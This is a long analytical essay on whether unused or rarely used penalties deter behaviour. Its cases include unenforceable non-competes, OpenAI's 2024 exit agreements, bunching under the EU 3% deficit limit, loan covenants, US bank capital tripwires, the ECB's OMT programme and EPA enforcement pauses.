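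The Uruguayan findings suggest that reminding people of a penalty can matter more than the exact odds of suffering it. This seems to conflict with Nagin's conclusion about certainty, but a percentage in a letter is a much less vivid sign of risk than a police officer on the corner. Uruguay's tax authority also audited more than one firm in ten over three years, so the experiment does not show that the threat would work equally well without any audits.

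### Non-compete clauses that courts will not enforce

American employment contracts provide a closer test of an empty threat. A *non-compete clause* bars an employee from joining or starting a rival business for some time after leaving. California and a few other states refuse to enforce such clauses against most employees, but many employers there use them anyway.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a national survey of about 11,500 people to compare employees who had signed a non-compete with those who had not. Whether or not their state enforced the clauses, employees with a non-compete were less likely to change jobs, and those who did move were more likely to go to a company that did not compete with their old one. They received about as many job offers as other employees, but often gave the clause as a reason for turning down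 an offer from a competitor, even where it had no legal force. They were more likely to do so if they expected a lawsuit.

Employers who use non-competes may differ in other ways that keep staff from leaving, so a survey cannot isolate the clause's effect. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, in *Clause and Effect*, avoided this problem by including non-competes at random in about 14,000 job offers from two finance firms to freelance recruiters. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 36–52%. Many workers seemed unaware that they had signed one until the firm contacted them after the job ended. The experiment did not test unenforceable clauses separately, but it supports the finding that people respond to a reminder.

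Most workers don't know the law on non-competes. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, reports survey results from J.J. Prescott and Evan Starr. About 75% of employees in states that enforce non-competes correctly believed the clauses were enforceable, while about 70% of employees in states that don't enforce them mistakenly believed the same. A large difference in law therefore produced a difference in belief of only about five percentage points.

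Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, concluded that this mistake probably leads employees to pass up better jobs. In an experiment, they told employees whether their own clause was enforceable. This changed what employees believed and expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to affect their decisions.

Employees may have good reasons to remain cautious even after they learn how a court would rule. An employer can sue even if it is bound to lose. If a worker would have to spend $20,000 on lawyers and sees a one in four chance of a lawsuit, the expected cost is $5,000, which may exceed the gain from a slightly better job. Other workers may feel they should keep a promise even if a judge wouldn't enforce it.

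### How fear fades and spreads

Fear of a penalty tends to fade when people test it. In 1990, the criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 police crackdowns on offences such as drunk driving and drug dealing. Crime appeared to fall at first in 15 of them, but most of the longer crackdowns soon began to lose their effect, sometimes without any drop in police effort. Sherman suggested that people overestimate their risk of being caught when a crackdown begins, then gradually learn how often they can get away with an offence.

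A penalty's deterrent effect can fade even when the penalty stays the same, as happened after Britain's drink-driving law of 1967. The law introduced a legal alcohol limit and a roadside breath test, and the publicity led drivers to expect frequent testing. According to the sociologist H. Laurence Ross, casualties fell sharply during the hours when people were most likely to have been drinking. But the police tested few drivers, and much of the improvement disappeared within a few years.

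Sherman also found that crime sometimes stayed down for a time after the police left. He therefore recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from place to place, so that each ends before people learn the true risk. A penalty that nobody has tested may similarly keep deterring people because they haven't learned the true risk. It could stop deterring them if someone breaks the rule without being punished and others hear about it.

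News of a punishment can also spread. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, and reported in 2005 that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all the effect came from other mills, whose operators apparently concluded the regulator was serious. Warnings and other measures without a fine had no detectable effect. Regulators that impose fines may also get tougher in ways that are harder to measure, so the two-thirds figure should not be taken as exact.

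Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms and reported in 2005 that 89% could recall an enforcement action against another company. About 63% had responded by taking some step to improve their own compliance. The researchers concluded that most of these firms were already complying, so the news mainly reminded them to check their procedures and reassured them that competitors were not getting away with cheating.

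A penalty that has never been used produces no news of its use, but people may still judge it by how the enforcer uses its milder powers. An enforcer with no record of using those powers depends more on reminders, lawyers' warnings and the wording of the rule.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity worth millions of dollars if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. The paperwork from OpenAI (2024) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release or lose any vested units, meaning equity already earned. The release prohibited disparaging statements "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" and required the signer to keep its terms secret. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal fees. Former staff could still give information to government agencies.

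The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in *Vox* in mid-May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "we have never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. Gizmodo then reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other senior executives, that threatened former employees with the loss of their equity. Some employees had been given only a week to decide.

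Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how many people signed its non-disparagement agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used an incomplete list of former staff to estimate that more than 500 might have signed. The true number may be lower, because several people on the list replied that they had never signed. The company had asked departing staff to sign the agreements since at least 2017, although the threat to their equity came later.

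During those years, apparently no signer publicly described the agreement. Their silence is informative because OpenAI could hardly have missed a public disclosure. If each of 500 signers had independently had a 1% chance of mentioning it, the chance that none of them would do so was under 1%, compared with about 13% for 200 signers. But people seldom discuss their exit paperwork in public anyway, so the silence alone does not prove that they feared for their equity.

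The clearest evidence of that fear comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign. In a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c began, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity he gave up would have made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Time put its value at about $2 million. He said he wanted to be free to criticise the company in future, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He evidently thought refusing to sign would cost him the money, even though OpenAI had never taken equity from anyone.

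On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released most of them from the ban on criticising it and promised to remove the ban from future exit paperwork. The exceptions were those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them. Kokotajlo therefore stood to keep his equity, but nobody can say what would have happened to it without the publicity.

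When the LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release from non-disparagement agreements. But Piper, commenting on the post, was confident that OpenAI had released most signers. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed earlier all told her they had received the release message, and she had heard from no one with an ordinary agreement who was still bound. Some people who had left before 2019 had to ask for a release.

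One of them had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and had no equity to lose. This person was released from the ban on criticism but worried that the secrecy clause still applied, and asked the company for permission before even mentioning the agreement. The threat to equity cannot explain this caution, but the agreement's other legal risks or a wish to keep a promise might.

Another signer, who had since joined the evaluator METR, wrote that the possible loss of money had never affected any decision. The signer had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, but wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would share confidential information. The signer thought that ordinary confidentiality duties, the companies' informal power over former colleagues and a desire to appear neutral discouraged criticism more than the threat to equity did. Some of the silence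 would therefore have continued without that threat.

Some former employees spoke up after the release. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of AI companies signed a public letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI's dangers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they made few specific allegations, so the agreements may not have been hiding many scandals. In April 2025, 12 former employees filed a court brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he had known about the exit agreements. Markov by then worked at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Public interest in OpenAI had also grown since the agreements were lifted, which could also explain the criticism.

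Even a slim chance of losing equity could have kept people quiet. For someone with $2 million at stake, a 5% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $100,000, and few people would gain that much from a critical blog post. It was also hard for signers to learn whether OpenAI would carry out the threat, because staying quiet did not test it and secrecy prevented them from discussing it openly with others.

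The case is strong evidence that a penalty can influence people without being used. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up most of his family's wealth because he took the threat seriously, and others had to weigh the same loss before signing. The case does not show how many signers would otherwise have criticised the company. But even if Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back equity was true, it was not evidence that the clause had been harmless.

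### Finding out what people expect

The simplest way to learn what people believe about a penalty is to ask them, preferably anonymously and before anyone has accused them of a breach. The questions should separate the chance of detection from the chance of punishment once detected, because an employee may be certain that the company would notice a critical article but would never sue over it. The questions should also cover what the person would do if the penalty disappeared.

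Survey answers may not reflect what people believe. In the Uruguayan survey, about 42% of the firms that had received no audit information put the chance of an audit at exactly 50%, which sometimes just means "I don't know". Leaving out those answers reduced the average estimate from 40.7% to 34.1%, still nearly three times the true figure. People may also exaggerate their respect for a rule when they suspect that the enforcer will read their answers.

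What people give up because of a penalty is usually better evidence of what they believe than what they say about it. Kokotajlo's refusal is an extreme example. A company may pay for insurance against a fine, turn down a profitable contract or delay a product while its lawyers check the rules. An outsider should ask whether the company would have done the same anyway, for example because a customer demanded it.

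Legal advice and internal warnings can show whether the penalty influenced a decision. If a manager drops a plan two days after a lawyer warns of a $10 million fine, the fine probably mattered. A warning that the company copies into its annual report every year is much weaker evidence. Lawyers may also overstate a risk because they expect more blame for missing a danger than for being too cautious. Such documents rarely become public except through leaks or lawsuits, so failing to find any is weak evidence that nobody was worried.

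Where possible, an outsider should compare people who know how the penalty works with similar people who do not. In an invented example, 30% of workers with an unenforceable non-compete would accept a competitor's offer, compared with 40% of those who have learned that the clause is void and 45% of workers who never had one. Mistaken beliefs about the law would then account for ten percentage points of the clause's effect, and other worries or a sense of obligation for the remaining five.

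The comparison works best if researchers decide at random who receives the information. People who look up the law themselves may already be planning to leave, so they would probably change jobs more often even if the information made no difference. Researchers should check again after several months, since the effect of the Uruguayan letters had roughly halved by the second year. In a company, researchers need to inform whoever makes the decision, because an engineer's fear of a fine may have little effect if the chief executive has never heard of it.

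## How parties behave close to the line

A party that believes in a penalty will often change course before it reaches the line. A factory may install a filter when its emissions approach the legal limit, or a company may repay some debt just before its lender checks its accounts. This behaviour is often the best available evidence that a penalty deters even though it has never been imposed, because a party has little reason to stop just short of a line unless it wants to cross it and fears the penalty.

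### Measuring a pile-up

*Bunching* is an unusual pile-up of cases just on the safe side of a line. Economists developed the standard way to measure it to study how people adjust their incomes to tax thresholds. They count the cases at each distance from the line, leave out the range around it and fit a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many cases would have fallen in that range without the rule. The amount of bunching is the number of cases on the safe side of that range beyond what the curve predicts.

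The table uses invented counts of factories that are fined if they emit more than 100 tonnes a year. Away from the limit, each band contains ten fewer factories than the one before, so a straight line fits well, though real data usually need a curve.

| Emissions (tonnes a year) | Factories expected from the fitted line | Actual factories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–85 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
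| 85–90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90–95 | 90 | 95 | +5 |
| 95–100 | 80 | 130 | +50 |
| 100–105 | 70 | 25 | −45 |
| 105–110 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| 110–115 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 115–120 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

There are 55 more factories than expected just below the limit and 55 fewer just above it. The simplest explanation is that 55 (about 42%) of the 130 factories that would have emitted between 100 and 110 tonnes dropped below the limit. The other 75 still exceed it.

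The result depends on the analyst's choices. A line fitted to all the bands would bend towards the pile-up and make it look smaller. Wide bands can also hide the pile-up, since a single band from 90 to 110 tonnes would contain 300 factories in both columns. Some pile-ups have nothing to do with the rule, because people like round numbers and may report 100 tonnes when the meter shows 102. The analyst should therefore check whether the pile-up existed before the rule, or appears in places with a different limit.

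A rule can also work without producing a pile-up just below the limit. Parties that cannot fully control their results keep a *buffer*, or safety margin. Suppose a factory's emissions are normally distributed around its target with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. To keep the chance of exceeding a 100-tonne limit at 5%, the factory has to aim for about 93.4 tonnes. Factories with less predictable emissions have to aim lower, so an industry that fears the penalty may spread out well below the limit.

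### The European Union's 3% deficit limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 limits the budget deficits of European Union members to 3% of GDP. A country that exceeds the limit can enter the *excessive deficit procedure*, in which the Council of member states' finance ministers sets a timetable for cutting the deficit. The Council can fine a country that uses the euro if it fails to act.

The Council has repeatedly held back. In 2003 it declined to step up the deficit procedure against France and Germany, and governments loosened the rules two years later. In July 2016 it found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which exposed them to fines of up to 0.2% of GDP. The European Commission, which proposes such penalties, then recommended setting both fines at zero, and the Council agreed.

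Governments reformed the rules in 2024. The 3% limit remains, but the Council now also sets each member a path for its net expenditure, as the European Commission explained in November 2025. According to Eurostat's *Euro area government deficit at 3.0% and EU at 3.1% of GDP* (2026), eleven members had deficits of at least 3% in 2025, led by Romania at 7.8% and Poland at 7.2%. By November 2026, ten members were in the procedure. EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) reported that the Commission was taking no further steps against eight of them for the time being, but recommended moving to the next stage against Bulgaria and Hungary.

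Bulgaria may become the first euro member fined for an excessive deficit. The Commission announced on 24 November that it would ask the finance ministers to approve a fine, according to Xinhua's *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国* (2026). Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026, and the Commission expected its deficit to reach 5% that year. The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026) reported that the prime minister called the proposal unfair because other countries were also failing to reduce their deficits. The ministers had apparently not decided by early December.

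Bulgaria's fine would be at most 0.02% of GDP, and the Council could repeat it every six months, so Bulgaria would pay no more than 0.04% of GDP a year. Cutting its deficit from 5% to 3% of GDP would take tax rises or spending cuts worth about 2% of GDP, fifty times as much. A government that cared only about the fine would pay it rather than cut the deficit. According to Federalna's *Evropska komisija upozorila 11 članica EU-a zbog prekoračenja budžetskih pravila* (2026), both Bulgaria and Hungary could also lose some EU funds. That is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

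Even so, the limit seems to have changed budgets. In *Bunching at 3 Percent*, Caselli and Wingender (2018) tested this for the International Monetary Fund with data from 1970 to 2017. They estimated what deficits would have looked like without the rule, rather than fitting a curve around the line, because they had far fewer observations than a tax authority would. They based the estimate on countries that had never adopted the rule, such as Switzerland and Turkey, and on other countries' figures from before they adopted it, giving more weight to those that most resembled countries about to adopt it.

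With the rule in place, about 20% of the observations had moved into the range from a 4.3% deficit to a 3.3% surplus. Of these, 86% came from larger deficits and 14% from larger surpluses. Caselli and Wingender therefore call the limit a "magnet". It reduced very high deficits. It may also have encouraged governments with large surpluses to loosen their budgets, but this effect was small and not statistically significant. On average, budget balances improved by 1.5% of GDP. Governments already just inside the limit also tightened their budgets, by about 1% of GDP, which suggests they wanted a buffer.

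In *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, the economist Willem Buiter criticised the 3% figure as arbitrary. If he was right, there is no obvious economic reason for deficits to gather around it. But the range that Caselli and Wingender found is more than seven percentage points wide and includes many breaches, so it is weaker evidence than a sharp pile-up just below 3% would be. Many countries also adopted the limit on the day they joined the EU, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the limit from that of membership.

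The political scientist Fabio Franchino estimated that euro governments under scrutiny through the procedure while they drafted their budgets cut their deficits by an average of 0.46% of GDP, even though it had never led to sanctions. Deficits often shrink after an unusually bad year anyway, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the comparison allows for this.

### Creative accounting and escape clauses

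Some of the improvement in reported deficits was not real. A government's debt should normally rise by about the size of its deficit, so a persistent gap between the two is a warning sign. If a government reports a deficit of €2.9 billion but its debt rises by €4.2 billion, it has to explain the other €1.3 billion. The gap may have an innocent cause, such as a change in exchange rates or the purchase of shares in a company. But Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff found in 2006 that the EU's rules had led governments to use such gaps to hide deficits, especially in recessions, when real cuts are most painful.

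Greece reported a deficit of 1.8% of GDP for 1999, which helped it qualify for the euro. In 2004 the official figure for 1999 was raised to 3.4%. France met the deficit limit legally in 1997, the year that decided which countries could adopt the euro first. Its state telephone company paid the government 37.5 billion francs, about 0.5% of GDP, and in return the government took over the future pensions of the company's employees. The payment lowered that year's deficit, but the government would have to pay the pensions for decades.

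The Council has been more willing to punish false figures than excessive deficits. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had misreported its health spending, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 because the state of Salzburg had misreported its debts. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, checks national figures and can amend them. In October 2026 it expressed a reservation about Bulgaria's 2025 data because it was still discussing how to record some of the road agency's operations.

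Governments sometimes publish unfavourable figures even when they have a reason to alter them. In September 2026 Italy's national statistics office confirmed a deficit of 3.1% for 2025, according to Euractiv's *L'Italie reste prisonnière du carcan budgétaire de l'UE* (2026). A figure below 3% would have allowed the Commission to end its deficit procedure against Italy. The result was a setback for the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, who faces an election in 2027.

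The EU has also changed what counts as a breach. An escape clause gives governments room for extra defence spending, and 19 of the 27 members had activated it by November 2026. The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) reported that Bulgaria put its 2025 deficit at 3.1% and Eurostat put it at 3.5%, but that the country was still within the limit because the clause covered some of the shortfall. Agence Europe's *European Commission aims to boost economic competitiveness through European Semester budgetary process* reported that the Commission attributed Germany's 2025 excess entirely to military spending and did not open a procedure.

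These governments hid nothing, and there may be good reasons to spend more on defence. But someone who counted only procedures would overestimate how far the limit had held deficits down. Malta's case is more straightforward. The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny* reported that the Commission proposed closing the procedure against Malta after its deficit fell below 3% in 2025.

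### Loan covenants

Companies that borrow from banks usually accept *covenants*, conditions they must meet throughout the loan. A financial covenant might require a company to keep its debt below four times its yearly earnings. If the company breaks the covenant, the lender can demand immediate repayment, even if the company has made every payment on time. The distance between a company's figure and the limit is its *slack*, which Ferracuti (2024) links to the chance of a violation.

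Accounting researchers have long suspected that managers act to avoid breaking debt covenants. *Large-Sample Evidence on the Debt Covenant Hypothesis* (Dichev and Skinner, 2002) tested this on a database of private loans to American companies. It measured how close each borrower was to its covenant limit each quarter, and found that unusually few borrowers fell just short of the required figure and unusually many just met it. It also found that lenders set the limits tightly, so borrowers crossed them fairly often, and not only when they were in financial trouble.

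Twenty years later, Bordeman and Demerjian (2022) repeated the analysis in *Do Borrowers Intentionally Avoid Covenant Violations?* and extended it to 2019. They still found the pile-up overall, but its size depended on the width of the bands used to count cases, and it was missing for the most common covenants. One possible reason is that loan contracts define earnings and debt in their own ways, so researchers who calculate these ratios from published accounts make small errors, which can spread out a sharp pile-up until it is no longer visible.

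More than a quarter of listed American companies violated a financial covenant at some point between 1996 and 2005. Lenders rarely used their right to demand immediate repayment, but having it gave them a great deal of influence. Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that after a violation companies replaced their chief executives more often, hired more turnaround specialists, made fewer acquisitions, invested less and sharply reduced their debt. Some might have made these changes without pressure from a lender, since companies often violate covenants because business is going badly.

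A covenant can also remain unbroken because the parties changed it. *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009) found that companies and lenders renegotiated over 90% of long-term loans before they were due, rarely because of distress or default and more often because of new information about the borrower or the economy. *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting* (Roberts) found that the typical bank loan is renegotiated five times, or once every nine months, and that each renegotiation significantly changes the covenants. A new limit is therefore weak evidence on its own that the borrower was about to break the old one.

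Lenders' standards also change with the market. The finance scholar Justin Murfin described how lenders abandoned financial covenants in large numbers while credit was easy, between 2002 and 2006, then moved to strict ones. His account suggests that many companies had fewer covenants to violate in 2006, so a low number of violations that year would not show that companies had become more careful.

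### Capital tripwires for American banks

The United States Congress set up tripwires for banks, called *prompt corrective action*, in 1991, after hundreds of failures had drained the fund that insures deposits. The tripwires depend on a bank's *capital*, the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under the original rules, a bank was "well capitalised" only if its capital was at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Below 8%, it had to limit its growth and submit a plan for raising more capital. If its capital fell to 2% of its unweighted assets, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

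Banks did build buffers, and by the mid-1990s the great majority were well capitalised, many by a wide margin. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques concluded in 2001 that banks had raised their capital ratios in response to the tripwires, including banks that already met the minimum, and had not offset this by making riskier loans. But banks were also very profitable in those years. Mark Flannery and Kasturi Rangan argued in 2008 that large banks built up capital because investors had stopped counting on a government rescue and were demanding more protection. Changes in the law helped weaken investors' expectation of a rescue, so the two explanations overlap.

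The buffers did not prevent the failures that began in 2008. Congress ordered a review of the tripwires, and CLMR's *Government Accountability Office Reports On Prompt Corrective Action Framework* says the review's scope included whether other financial indicators would help regulators act on trouble at a bank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2011 that regulators had used the tripwires about ten times as often since 2008 as before. Yet every bank that set off a capital tripwire and then failed cost the insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, the losses were about the same as at failed banks that had never set one off.

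The main problem was that capital is a late sign of trouble. Under the accounting rules of the time, banks recorded a loss on a loan only once it was probable, and managers had some freedom to decide when that was. Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, all fully counted in its risk-weighted assets, and $10 million of capital. It reports a ratio of 10% and is classed as well capitalised. If it is going to lose $6 million on loans that it still values in full, its true ratio is about 4%. The tripwire is not triggered until the bank records the losses, and by then it may have little capital left.

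Washington Mutual, the largest bank ever to fail in the United States, officially remained well capitalised until regulators closed it in September 2008, after depositors had withdrawn billions of dollars. IndyMac, a Californian mortgage lender, stayed above the 10% capital line in the first quarter of that year only because its regulator let it count $18 million received in May as if it had arrived by the end of March. It failed in July. From the reported ratio, an outsider could not have distinguished IndyMac from a bank that had stayed just above the line by cutting its risks in time.

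### Telling restraint from its imitations

A party can end up just inside a line because it restrained itself, reported false figures or persuaded someone to change the rule. Suppose a loan limits a company's debt to four times its yearly earnings. The company owes $390 million and expects to earn $95 million, which gives a ratio of about 4.1. It could repay $10 million of debt, improperly record $3 million of next year's profit early, or persuade the lender to raise the limit to 4.25. Any of these would let it report compliance, but only repaying the debt would make the loan safer.

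To tell them apart, an outsider needs an independent measurement and the original text of the rule.

| What the party did | Reported result | Independent measurement, current rule | Independent measurement, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained itself | Inside the line | Inside | Inside |
| Reported false figures | Inside the line | Outside | Outside |
| Got the rule redefined | Inside the line | Inside | Outside |

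In Gujarat, repeat readings of factories' pollution provided the independent measurement. For financial figures, an analyst can compare reported profits with the cash that came in. Recording profit early also tends to leave a shortfall in the following year's accounts, so later figures and corrections are useful even when they arrive too late to prevent the damage.

One-off measures like France's pension payment are harder to classify because they involve real money but improve the deficit only temporarily. Comparing deficits for several years before and after the deadline will usually reveal them. If a government's deficit falls to 2.9% in the year of the test and returns to 4% the next, the government has probably moved the cost to another year rather than reduced it.

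The outsider can then look for three signs that a party takes the line seriously: a buffer, expensive preparation and, where there are many parties, a cluster of them just on the safe side. Buffers should be larger for parties with less predictable results, and should grow when the limit tightens. Preparation is more convincing when it costs a lot and the party has no other use for it. A bank selling new shares at a low price to stay above a capital tripwire is therefore better evidence than a bank whose ratio rose because of a good year. Each sign can also reflect concern for reputation or pressure from investors rather than fear of the official penalty.

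If parties are really holding back, a pile-up in their reported figures should also appear in a measure they do not control. In the invented factory example, 55 more factories than expected reported figures just below the limit. If accurate outside readings of the same factories showed an excess of only 20, restraint would explain roughly 20 of the 55 and false reporting the other 35.

This comparison needs at least dozens of cases. A single result just inside a limit, such as the dishonesty score that the AI company xAI reported for one of its models, could be a coincidence, a sign of restraint or the product of a convenient test. With so few cases, an outsider has to rely on what the party did as it approached the line and whether someone else can repeat the measurement.

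## What is learned when a threat is announced, withdrawn or first used

When a penalty stays the same for decades, an analyst has little to compare. Companies that comply throughout may fear the penalty, but they may also be acting from habit or have nothing to gain from a breach. A sudden change in the threat can separate these explanations, because habits and the gains from a breach usually stay the same. If pollution rises when inspectors stop work, for example, fear of inspection was probably holding it down.

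A change in a penalty or its enforcement affects only parties near the margin. If weaker enforcement lowers the expected cost of a breach from $10 million to $6 million, only companies that would gain between those two amounts have a reason to react. If no company reacts, the penalty may have no deterrent effect, or there may be no companies in that range.

A fair test needs a comparison group that the change did not affect, as when measuring the effect of a rule. *Difference-in-differences* compares how outcomes moved in the two groups, and assumes that they would have moved by the same amount without the change.

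The timing of the change should be unrelated to the behaviour under study. A regulator may suspend inspections because factories are already struggling to comply, and a company that withdraws its own promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, chooses when to do so. In either case, behaviour might have changed then anyway. Nothing else that affects behaviour should change at the same time, and this is often the hardest condition to meet.

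### The European Central Bank's unused bond-buying programme

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Italy and Spain might default or leave the euro. They demanded higher interest rates to lend to the two governments, which made the debts harder to repay and a default more likely. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In August he announced that the bank might buy government bonds, and on 6 September it published the terms of its Outright Monetary Transactions programme. The ECB would buy bonds with one to three years left to run, without a fixed limit, if the government that issued them accepted a European rescue programme and its economic conditions. The ECB has never bought a bond under Outright Monetary Transactions.

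The ECB's promise to buy bonds is an offer of support rather than a penalty, and an investor who sells Italian bonds breaks no rule. But the promise deters bets against a country's debt, because anyone betting that its bonds will fall stands to lose money if the ECB starts buying them. In Schelling's terms, it worked like a threat, since investors' belief in it made the purchases unnecessary.

The economists Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza estimated that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year bond yields by about two percentage points. A bond's *yield* is the annual return investors get at its current price, so it falls when the price rises. According to Central Banking's *ECB paper quantifies OMT benefits*, the economists used high-frequency data to measure how yields moved close to each announcement, and allowed for other economic news. German and French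 two-year yields hardly changed, so a general fall in European interest rates is an unlikely explanation. Lenza (2015), in *The financial and macroeconomic effects of OMT announcements*, added that the lower yields had probably helped lending and economic activity in Italy and Spain.

The ECB acted because yields were high, so the date was a response to investors' behaviour. Over several months, yields might have fallen for other reasons, such as budget cuts or an agreement between governments, but these are much less plausible explanations for a sharp move around an announcement. But a short window leaves out any effect that investors had anticipated and any change of mind in the following weeks.

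If investors expected to lose 40% of their money in a default and cared only about average returns, each percentage point of annual default risk would add about 0.4 points to the yield. A two-point fall in the yield would then mean that investors saw the yearly chance of default drop by about five percentage points. Investors also demand extra compensation for uncertainty, so this rough estimate probably overstates the true drop.

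Prices can measure the effect of the ECB's promise because investors must judge the likelihood of defaults and rescues that may never happen, and their profits depend on judging correctly. Most penalties have no such market. A company's share price reflects possible fines, but an expected fine of $5 million is 0.01% of the value of a company worth $50 billion, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price movements.

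Bond prices also reflect only what investors believe, so they cannot establish whether the ECB would have bought the bonds, particularly if a government had refused the conditions. In May 2018, when Italy faced possible new elections that might strengthen parties hostile to the euro, its two-year yield jumped by more than a percentage point in a day. The programme was still in place, but investors apparently doubted that it would protect a government that rejected the terms.

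### The relaxation of American pollution enforcement in 2020

On 26 March 2020, the EPA announced that it did not expect to penalise companies for missing routine monitoring and reporting if it agreed that COVID-19 was the cause. It still told companies to comply where "reasonably practicable" and to document their decisions. The policy ended on 31 August, according to the EPA's *Frequent Questions About the Temporary COVID-19 Enforcement Policy*. The policy lowered q in the deterrence condition, the chance that a detected breach would lead to a penalty. It may also have lowered p, the chance of detection, because the EPA relies heavily on companies to report their own pollution.

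In *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, Persico and Johnson (2020) compared counties that had at least six plants required to report toxic emissions to the federal government with counties that had fewer. Using daily readings from 24 February to 25 April, they estimated that the announcement raised fine-particle pollution in the first group by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the second. They mostly describe this as an increase of about 12%, although one passage of the draft puts it at 9%. The version published in 2021 kept the estimate of about 12%.

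This is weaker evidence of deterrence than it may seem, because many states ordered people to stay at home within days of the EPA's announcement, and the effects on traffic and industry differed from county to county. If a refinery in one county kept running while offices in another closed, pollution in the first county would have risen relative to the second even if enforcement had not changed. Persico and Johnson used mobile phone data to adjust for how much less people travelled, but travel is only a rough guide to what factories were doing. Their draft also linked one extra microgram of pollution to nearly twice the death rate from COVID-19. An effect that large suggests counties with many plants may also have differed in how early or how badly the virus hit them.

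EPA head Andrew Wheeler dismissed a later version of the study, according to Canary Media's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases*. A smaller study of California, *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, concluded that the oil industry could have been polluting as much after the state's shutdown as before it, but found too little evidence to say the same of manufacturing.

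The date of the policy was also linked to companies' behaviour. Nost, Breseman and colleagues report in *More Permission to Pollute* that the head of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby group, had written to President Trump six days earlier to ask for leniency on routine testing and reporting. Some companies evidently expected to have trouble complying, or wanted to stop complying, before the EPA changed anything.

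Nost and colleagues found a clearer effect on reporting than anyone has shown on pollution. In March and April 2020, plants carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a fall of 40%. Only 325 facilities told the EPA that the pandemic had kept them from submitting their water pollution reports, but 16,550 submitted reports late or not at all. However, the number of missing reports had been higher in three of the previous 20 years. Some of the smokestack tests may also have been missed because plants were closed or staff were sick.

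Reported breaches of water pollution permits fell by about 20% over the same period, from 25,000 to 20,000. They would fall by the same amount, with no improvement in the water, if a fifth of the usual reports were missing and the rest showed breaches at the normal rate. The number of reported breaches can therefore fall as enforcement weakens. SkyTruth's *EPA’s temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting* (2022) describes a similar drop in reports of pollution incidents.

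### A cleaner test from the 2018–19 government shutdown

A budget dispute over President Trump's proposed border wall had interrupted the EPA's work a little over a year earlier. The federal government partly shut down on 22 December 2018. The EPA had money for one more week, then sent home more than nine in ten of its roughly 14,000 employees from 29 December to 27 January. The dispute had nothing to do with power plants, so the timing of the shutdown was much closer to accidental than that of the pandemic policy.

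In *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) found that coal-fired power plants emitted more soot and other particles during the EPA furlough because they temporarily cut back on the equipment that cleans their exhaust. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably increase. Plants have to measure those two gases continuously, so the absence of inspectors made little difference to the chance of getting caught.

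The gases served as a comparison group within the same plants. Cold weather or higher demand for electricity would probably have raised all the emissions together, but only particles, which inspectors had to check, rose. A manager who became careless over the holidays would also have had no reason to neglect particles alone.

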